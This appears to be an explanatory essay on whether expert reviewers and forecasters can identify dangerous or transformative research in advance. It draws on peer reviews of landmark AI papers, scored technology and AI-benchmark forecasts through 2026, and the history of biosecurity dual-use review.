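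One NIPS reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) expected the paper to get a lot of attention. The second called the method a trivial extension of earlier work. The third hesitated to accept it because the contribution seemed "rather incremental", consisting mainly of applying a known approach to harder problems with bigger networks. Developers later used the same basic method to turn language models, which had only predicted text, into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. Someone reading the research plan could have guessed at this use, because a method that needs only a person's preference can in principle train a system to do anything that people can judge. But the stated purpose was to communicate human goals to AI systems, so a risk panel might well have approved it as safety research.

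By 2020 the signs were much clearer. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages the year before because of worries about misuse, could attempt tasks it had not been trained for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had nearly the same design but was more than a hundred times larger. When given a few examples of a task in its prompt, such as English phrases with their French translations, GPT-3 could often complete the next one without further training. The team trained eight models of different sizes, and this ability grew with size.

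The four NeurIPS reviewers of the GPT-3 paper disagreed about whether its results were surprising. The first called the model's ability "unforeseen" and recommended the paper for the best paper award. The second pointed out that GPT-2 had used the same mechanism. The third thought that either these models could reason surprisingly well or the field's tests were too weak to show that they couldn't. The fourth found the gains "not that surprising", since the model had used more data and computing, and thought the paper lacked scientific insight. The meta-review, which sums up the decision, similarly described the contribution as largely engineering.

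The sceptical fourth reviewer also asked whether a better language model would be able to reason with numbers, and whether the improvement would continue with a thousand times as many parameters. These were some of the best questions in the reviews, and a risk panel would have wanted answers to both.

A sixth case would be reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make language models reason at length. OpenAI introduced this approach to the public with its o1 model in 2024 but did not submit the training method to a conference, so there are no referees' reports to compare with the others.

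### Where the forecasts fell short

Four of the five papers have public reviews, 13 in all. The table shows how many reviewers explicitly predicted that the work would be very influential, how many expected it to be useful outside the area where the researchers had tested it, and how many mentioned misuse.

| | Predicted large influence | Expected use outside the tested area | Mentioned misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
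| Word2vec (second paper) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Transformer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Human preferences | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

These counts are rough, and a stricter or more generous reader would change some of them. Still, the reviewers predicted influence better than they predicted how far the work would spread. In the chain of judgments, they had some success with P(matters | works) and very little with the next factor. This doesn't prove they would have failed to predict the spread if asked, because a reviewer who didn't mention computer programs wasn't predicting that a translation model would be useless for them.

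The GPT-3 reviewers discussed misuse because the paper had a section on it. They considered biased output, energy use and fake news articles, which people in the team's experiment could tell from real ones only 52% of the time. The meta-review concluded that the paper dealt thoroughly with the danger of malicious use. Nobody mentioned breaking into computer networks, and they had little reason to, since GPT-3 couldn't do it. The reviewers assessed the existing model, as conferences ask, but a risk panel would have had to consider its successors.

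Reviewers repeatedly complained about unfair comparisons. Two word2vec reviewers objected to the larger training set, one reviewer of the human-preferences paper was unimpressed by the move to bigger networks, and the fourth GPT-3 reviewer thought it unfair to compare the model with much smaller ones. These criticisms are scientifically correct, because a test of whether an idea is good should hold data and computing constant. Otherwise the idea gets credit for gains that came from more data or computing. But someone who wants to know what a system will be able to do should count those gains in full. A risk panel that judged papers the way a conference does, or used its novelty scores, would have marked these projects down for the scale they had in common.

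Some people foresaw the benefits of scale. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected it to improve their network, and Mikolov's team cited it in defense of their paper. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in an essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform those that rely on human expertise. OpenAI then spent heavily, betting that a larger version of GPT-2 would perform much better.

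A panel could not simply have relied on the enthusiasts, because neural networks also had enthusiasts in the 1980s, and by Krizhevsky and colleagues' own account the networks did not live up to their expectations. For about twenty years the sceptics made better forecasts. A panel that restricted neural-network research in 1990 because its advocates expected great things would have been right about the technology but decades too early.

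### What language researchers expected in 2022

The reviews come from a handful of people, but a survey shows more broadly what specialists believed about scale two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 natural language processing researchers who had each published at least two papers with the field's main association in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

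Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, given all the data and computing that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the largest gap between guessed and actual agreement in the survey. Most respondents (72%) thought the field put too much emphasis on scale. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure drawn from linguistics, and 51% thought it would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

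The statement was extreme, so the 17% isn't clear evidence of a failed forecast. Someone could expect larger models to become very powerful and still doubt that they would solve practically everything. Reinforcement learning and training from human feedback have also contributed a lot to today's leading systems, so a respondent who disagreed could claim to have been right.

The answers about linguistic structure look worse, because language models have since become far more capable without the hand-built representations that half the respondents considered necessary. Even this forecast is technically correct if at least one important problem requires such representations. But a panel with these views in 2022 would probably have paid too much attention to projects that built linguistics into their models and too little to projects that made ordinary models larger.

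In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Many researchers therefore took the results of scale seriously, even though they doubted that scale was enough.

The sample has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues reached about 5% of the people who qualified. Of those who responded, 58% were in the United States and 73% worked in universities, whereas companies were training the largest models. Many had heard of the survey through Twitter. With 327 answers, the margin of sampling error on the 17% is only about four points, but that doesn't account for bias in who chose to respond.

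The gap between 17% and 47% shows that specialists misjudged what other specialists thought, presumably because those who argued for scale were more vocal. A review panel member who tries to represent the field's opinion may instead represent the views of its most vocal researchers. Panels could guard against this by collecting private answers from many researchers, as Michael's team did, instead of asking a few members what the consensus is.

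### The papers that came to nothing

In these case histories, experts underrated the work behind modern AI. The cases are weaker evidence than they appear to be for the claim that experts can't recognise dangerous research in advance, because somebody chose them after learning how they turned out.

The transformer paper was submission number 3,058 to its conference. Thousands of other papers went through the same process that year, and reviewers no doubt called many of them incremental, probably correctly in nearly all cases. Looking only at the papers that later changed the field leaves out these correct dismissals and keeps the mistaken ones.

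The same problem affects the signs of success. All five projects did better with more data or computing, but that property is a poor warning sign if many other papers share it. Suppose that ten papers out of 10,000 lead to broad new abilities, and that all ten have this property, but so do a fifth of the others. A panel that flagged every paper with the property would catch all ten, but it would also flag 1,998 others, so only about one flagged paper in 200 would lead to broad new abilities. That low rate is mainly due to the one-fifth figure, which is invented, and case histories of famous papers can't provide the real one.

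The NIPS conference that accepted a word2vec paper also accepted a rival paper on learning word vectors. The rival's researchers reported results comparable to the best available, using a quarter of the data and less than a tenth of the computing time. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer praised the rival method's efficiency and judged its word vectors as good as or better than those from the more complicated models that Mikolov's team had used. The reviewer's main reservation was that the approach was not very novel, which is close to what reviewers said about word2vec.

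It would have been hard to tell from the reviews alone which of the two papers would become famous. Mikolov attributes word2vec's success partly to the free software the team released with the paper, which made its results easy to reproduce. The release had little to do with the idea, and a proposal might not have mentioned it. The existence of the rival paper also suggests that stopping word2vec would not have delayed word vectors by much.

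Hindsight adds a further distortion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. Whichever ending people heard, they rated it as more likely, given the facts in the account, than people who had not heard it. Anyone who reads the transformer paper today has the same problem. Its remark about faster training was an ordinary claim for a machine-learning paper in 2017, but now looks like an announcement of what was to come.

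Public reviews are less prone to this than memoirs, because the reviewers wrote them without knowing the outcome. But they are a selected sample, because for these years NeurIPS posted reviews only of papers it accepted, so important work it rejected is missing. Stories about rejected papers tend to come from people who were later vindicated, like Mikolov, and researchers whose rejected ideas went nowhere seldom have an occasion, such as an award ceremony, to tell theirs.

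These cases show only that competent reviewers sometimes fail to foresee how far an idea will spread, even when they have seen the results. That is enough to rule out any scheme that depends on reviewers never making this mistake. The cases don't show how often reviewers make it, or how many harmless projects they would have to flag to make it less often.

### What a fair sample would look like

A fair test would fix the list of projects before anyone looked at their outcomes. The simplest version would follow every submission to a conference in a given year, including the rejected ones, for ten years. Even that might be too short, given how long some of the Hindsight discoveries took to reach use. Much of the effort would also be wasted, since very few of the submissions would lead to broad new abilities.

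Medical researchers who study rare diseases use a design that takes less work, the case-control study, in which they compare everyone known to have the disease with a sample of people who don't. AI researchers could take 30 papers that led to general abilities and 300 others chosen at random from the same conferences and years. Reviewers would then judge all 330 without being told which were which. If they flagged a fifth of the ordinary papers, the margin of error on that false positive rate would be about 4.5 percentage points. If they caught half of the important ones, the margin on their sensitivity would be about 18 points, because there are only 30 of them. The researchers couldn't measure precision directly, since they chose the proportion of important papers themselves, but they could calculate it using an estimate of the base rate.

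The reviewers should see only what a proposal would have contained, so someone would have to remove the results from each paper and rewrite the rest as a plan. That person would have to be unaware of which papers had become famous, or they might unconsciously emphasize hints of a paper's later success.

Finding reviewers who don't already know the answers is harder. No machine-learning specialist can now read a description of the transformer without recognising it. One option is to take the reviews written at the time, remove names and telltale details, and have outsiders score them for predictions of importance and generality. Another is to use a language model trained only on text from before the papers appeared, which would be free of hindsight but might differ a good deal in skill from a human panel. The cleanest option is to collect judgments on current proposals and wait to see how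 the research turns out.

It would also be better to define outcomes by whether leading models use a technique, and on how many kinds of task it improves them, than by expert opinion. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields and found that only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent, even though respondents broadly agreed that generalisation, adaptability and reasoning were the main criteria for intelligence. If specialists can't agree on whether today's systems are intelligent, their impressions are a poor way to decide which old papers produced general abilities.

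Even then, credit for the 2012 network would have to be divided among several projects. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the network could not have succeeded without the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, which attracted little attention for its first couple of years, or without CUDA, Nvidia's software for running non-graphics programs on graphics chips. CUDA was not an AI project, so a sample drawn from AI conferences would leave it out.

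## How well experts forecast technology and AI progress

The conference reviewers of the transformer and GPT-3 papers were judging finished work, and few tried to predict what it would lead to. Other experts have made deliberate forecasts about technology, often with dates, and researchers have later checked how many came true. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because the researchers defined success very differently.

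### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 with the help of eight experts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

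Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant this as a probability, though they may not have. His reason is that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. If he is right, they were badly overconfident.

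About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in all other fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) quotes Albright's explanation that these technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged the forecasts. A forecast counted as entirely correct if anyone in any country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it by 2020, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts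 about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Other collections of forecasts did worse. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues examined about 300 technology forecasts that each named a year. It counted a forecast as successful if the year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. Of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead, 38% to 39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of the longer ones. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, including some about population, energy and the economy.

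| | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average verdict of eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or longer | Part of about 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, for ten years or longer | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

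Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose somebody in 1990 forecast a new weapon for 2020. The 30% rule allows an error of nine years either way, so the weapon would have to arrive between 2011 and 2029. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail by that rule but pass by Kott and Perconti's, which doesn't penalize early arrival. For a reviewer of dangerous research, a technology that arrives earlier than forecast may be worse than one that arrives later, because nobody will have prepared for it.

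Mullins found nearly the same success rate across time spans: 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the 30% rule gives a 30-year forecast a window three times as wide as a ten-year one, so the similar rates don't mean that the distant future is as predictable as the near future.

The forecasting method seemed to matter more. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts made by asking experts. This fits Albright's explanation, but the comparison is weak. Almost all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and most of the trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. The choice of documents could easily account for much of the difference between methods.

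### What the scores leave out

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that wanted to know how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much from these old exercises.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 report predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check decades later. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, so the 35% success rate leaves out more than two-fifths of the sample.

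Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but badly calibrated if they were 90% confident. Kott and Perconti removed even the verbal caveats, rewriting statements that a technology was possible as statements that it would exist.

Muehlhauser would have liked to compare the experts' scores with those of an ordinary poll or a simple extrapolation from the same date, but such comparisons rarely exist. Without them, a high success rate may only mean that the experts made easy predictions, such as that the world's population will keep growing. The forecasters also may not have tried very hard, since few had reason to expect that anyone would check.

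Muehlhauser also complains that people who argue about long-range forecasting tend to pick examples that suit them. The available examples are already biased, because people are more likely to remember predictions that came true. In 2014, newspapers celebrated predictions Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier, which they would not have done if he had got everything wrong. Kott and Perconti know of no numerical scoring of those predictions.

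Kott and Perconti checked whether predicted technologies arrived, but not whether the technologies that arrived had been predicted. They identify this gap in their own study and in the field generally, and it is the most serious one for prospective review. It resembles measuring a reviewer's precision without measuring their sensitivity. For example, if forecasters named 81 technologies and 62 of them arrived, their precision would be about 77%. But if 200 important technologies arrived in the same period, the forecasters would have foreseen only 31% of them. A panel looking for danger needs the second figure, which none of these studies provides.

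### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided several of these problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, it gathered numerical forecasts from 169 people and rewarded them for accuracy. Some participants were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who were selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects.

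By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

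| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI could have produced all four. The result is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four, and it isn't enough on its own to conclude that superforecasters are badly calibrated about AI.

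The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did. The median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram among the experts and $4.50 among the superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

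Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat trend extension. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

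The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their views about catastrophic risks this century. On this evidence, a review panel that is split over whether a capability could cause a catastrophe can't settle the matter by siding with the members who have the best forecasting records.

### Forecasts since 2025

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so later forecasters had more information. In a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

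| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022. Most participants had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Some also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the top FrontierMath score to 24%.

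The forecasters' largest miss on a benchmark was in hacking, the skill on the list most closely tied to harm. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, a forecast more about corporate behaviour than technology. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", largely because they doubted that models could help novices much in biology. OpenAI did raise it. They correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

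The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks more conventional opinion through monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also includes 60 superforecasters, drawn from the most accurate 2% of entrants in a US intelligence agency's tournament and from people certified by a commercial forecasting firm (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

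In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader replied that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

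The panel's next forecasts of programming ability were also low. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, when the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Almost all the growth they expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left.

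In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these and other forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a panel member, had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100bn in July. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

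Grading forecasts before their deadline tends to make forecasters look too cautious. If someone predicts that AI will score 50% by the end of the year, a higher score in July shows that the prediction was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until the year ends. An October tally will therefore include many of the underestimates and miss many of the overestimates. This effect can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%, but it is a reason to wait until January before judging how one-sided the 2026 forecasts were.

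Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. Even so, its revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38bn a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn.

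Forecasters have also done better on some of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd and most other panel members correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. AI Digest's participants overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

As of late 2026, most experts and superforecasters still err in the same direction as in 2022, at least on benchmarks and revenue. They have adjusted their forecasts, but only slightly compared with the size of their errors. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the panel's experts raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

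The same correction does not necessarily apply to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date moved from 2061 to 2047 in successive surveys of AI researchers, but also that people have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away. The expert panel's median in spring 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century, was 2050, also 24 years away. The definitions of AGI differ, and nobody can score these forecasts yet.

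### Why forecasts of test scores run low

Part of the error comes from how people read percentages. Todd admits to having treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the equivalent of a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor. If the odds double at regular intervals from a starting score of 2%, the scores are

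2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%

The score rises by 12 points over the first three intervals and by 43 over the next three, although the underlying rate of improvement stays the same. Extending a straight line through the early scores therefore gives a forecast that is far too low. Near the top, the curve flattens and a straight line gives a forecast that is too high, which may be why forecasters overestimated later scores on SWE-bench Verified when the score was already 72%.

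Correcting this error requires only arithmetic. Todd's other mistake was harder to avoid. In early 2025, AI progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, but nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the rule of extending the trend, but this time the rule gave too low a figure. The record may mark the start of a faster trend or a jump ahead of the old one, and several more models will be needed to tell which.

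A higher index does not translate directly into practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks taken from the organization's work. Even if a panel knew next year's index exactly, it would still have to guess whether models could carry out a particular kind of attack.

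### Forecasting a break

In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast. Specifically, they estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would contain at least as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power.

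The median AI expert gave this speed-up a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI systems had done better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement therefore depended on a result that researchers can test for. A similar result on day-long tasks would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected it.

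The superforecasters and experts disagreed about harm. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of world energy use in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up did not close the gap, because the superforecasters doubted that faster AI research would overcome physical obstacles and human intervention. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But the result suggests that a panel could agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about the last factor in the chain, P(harmful | works, matters and general).

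### Knowing when without knowing which

All of these forecasts are about when a technology will arrive or how high a score will be, not which research project will be responsible. Someone can be good at forecasting dates and scores and have no skill at identifying the project.

Suppose that 10,000 AI projects start in a year, that each has an independent 1% chance of improving leading systems, and that all the improvements are the same size. The expected number of successes is 100, with a standard deviation of

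√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

A forecaster who knows only these figures can predict the year's total successes to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, but would give every project the same 1% chance and so could not tell the 100 successes from the 9,900 failures.

In 1967, Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere by 2000. They could do so because computing was getting steadily cheaper. They did not have to foresee the microprocessor, which did not exist yet, or know who would invent it.

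Real AI projects are not independent, and their effects are far from equal. If progress depended on large advances that averaged about five a year, chance alone could produce anywhere from one to nine or ten in a given year, and the trend would be jagged. Gundlach and colleagues found that two inventions account for most of the measured gains in efficiency, which suggests that methods do advance unevenly. The overall trend can still look smooth because companies increase their computing power according to plan, and because many teams work on the same obstacles, so when one approach fails, another often succeeds at about the same time.

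That kind of substitution makes it easier to predict when an ability will arrive. It also makes it less useful to know which project will produce it, because if a panel stops that project, another team may soon produce the same ability. A panel would most want to identify projects with no close substitute, and these are also the most likely to cause a break that trend forecasters miss.

Trends provide some information about which projects to examine. In 2022, anyone who trusted the trend in language models had good reason to look harder at them than at systems built on hand-written rules. But that only narrows the search to a field in which thousands of people work. The evidence that experts can pick out individual methods within that field is much weaker. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, specialists did no better than guessing.

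Errors about timing can also lead reviewers to misjudge projects. A reviewer in 2024 who shared the median view that AI would not solve a great open problem in mathematics for 30 years would have seen little urgency in a proposal to improve mathematical reasoning. The reviewer might have underrated the proposal's effects even with a perfect understanding of its method.

A review panel could check its own probabilities against trend forecasts from professional forecasters or AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots were statistically level with the professionals. If a panel gives each of 100 proposals a 10% chance of causing a sudden leap in AI ability within a year, it is implicitly predicting ten leaps. If past trends show about one a year, and the panel has no evidence that this is changing, its probabilities are on average about ten times too high.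 The panel could scale them all down, but it would be no closer to knowing which proposal would cause the leap.

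## How biologists have tried to spot dangerous research in advance

Biologists have the longest record of trying to spot dangerous research in advance, whereas grant panels and technology forecasters mostly look for research that will succeed. The US government introduced safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft replacement for them.

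Those guidelines deal mainly with accidents. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, officials and scientists also began to worry that somebody might misuse published results. The US government later called the most worrying work dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate life-science research whose results somebody could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Much of the argument since then has been about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that, for example, it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. They usually do this to learn how the pathogen might evolve or to help design vaccines.

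### A surprise and a late alarm

Australian scientists altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, while trying to develop a contraceptive for controlling rodents. In 2001, they reported that the new version had unexpectedly killed many of the mice, including vaccinated ones. A reviewer reading the plan would have seen a pest-control project, but after the results were published, other scientists worried that the same approach might make related human viruses deadlier.

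It is hard to say whether a better reviewer could have foreseen the result. Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that the Australian scientists later argued that earlier work by others had already indicated how to make viruses more lethal. They may be right, but such connections are much easier to see afterwards.

In 2003, a report from the US National Academies listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended reviewing them before they began. These included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or change which species it infects. The list gave reviewers results to watch for, but they still had to predict which projects would produce them. It would not have helped with the mousepox project unless somebody had guessed that a contraceptive would produce one of these results.

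The next famous case was easier to foresee. In late 2011, two research groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing how an altered H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. The subject of the research was greater transmissibility, which had been on the National Academies list for eight years. But the alarm came only when the finished papers reached the journals. In 2007, a government advisory board had proposed a system for reviewing such work, but successive administrations had not formally responded.

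The board first recommended that the journals leave out some details. About 40 flu researchers agreed to a moratorium, which lasted a year. The board later supported publishing revised versions of both papers, citing new information about their risks and benefits. It split 12 to 6 on one of them. One member complained that the process was biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. Rappert points out that the board's 2007 framework described who should review what, but not how to weigh future harm against future benefit.

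The government later paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported, but by then the H5N1 results were public. More foresight would probably have made little difference in that case, because anyone who compared the plans with the list could have raised the question years earlier.

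### Reviewers flag almost nothing

These two cases are famous partly because there are so few others. Rappert collected the numbers that journals and funders had released about their own reviews.

| | Period | Number examined | Flagged for possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 |
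| Wellcome Trust, a British funder | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300 for possible misuse, and the Nature group about one in 2,600. The Nature group rejected none of its 28 flagged manuscripts over concerns about misuse. The Wellcome Trust, which reviewed proposals rather than finished papers, turned down its two later cases because their scientific quality was too low. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal review of civilian research since 2003 had found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

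One explanation is that very little of the research was dangerous. Almost any finding could conceivably help somebody do harm, but most biology has nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous, so a sensible reviewer would let nearly everything through. The head of the main US institute funding biodefence research reportedly said that the NIH had never concluded in hindsight that it should not have funded or published a project. That record is reassuring only if the NIH was good at recognising such mistakes.

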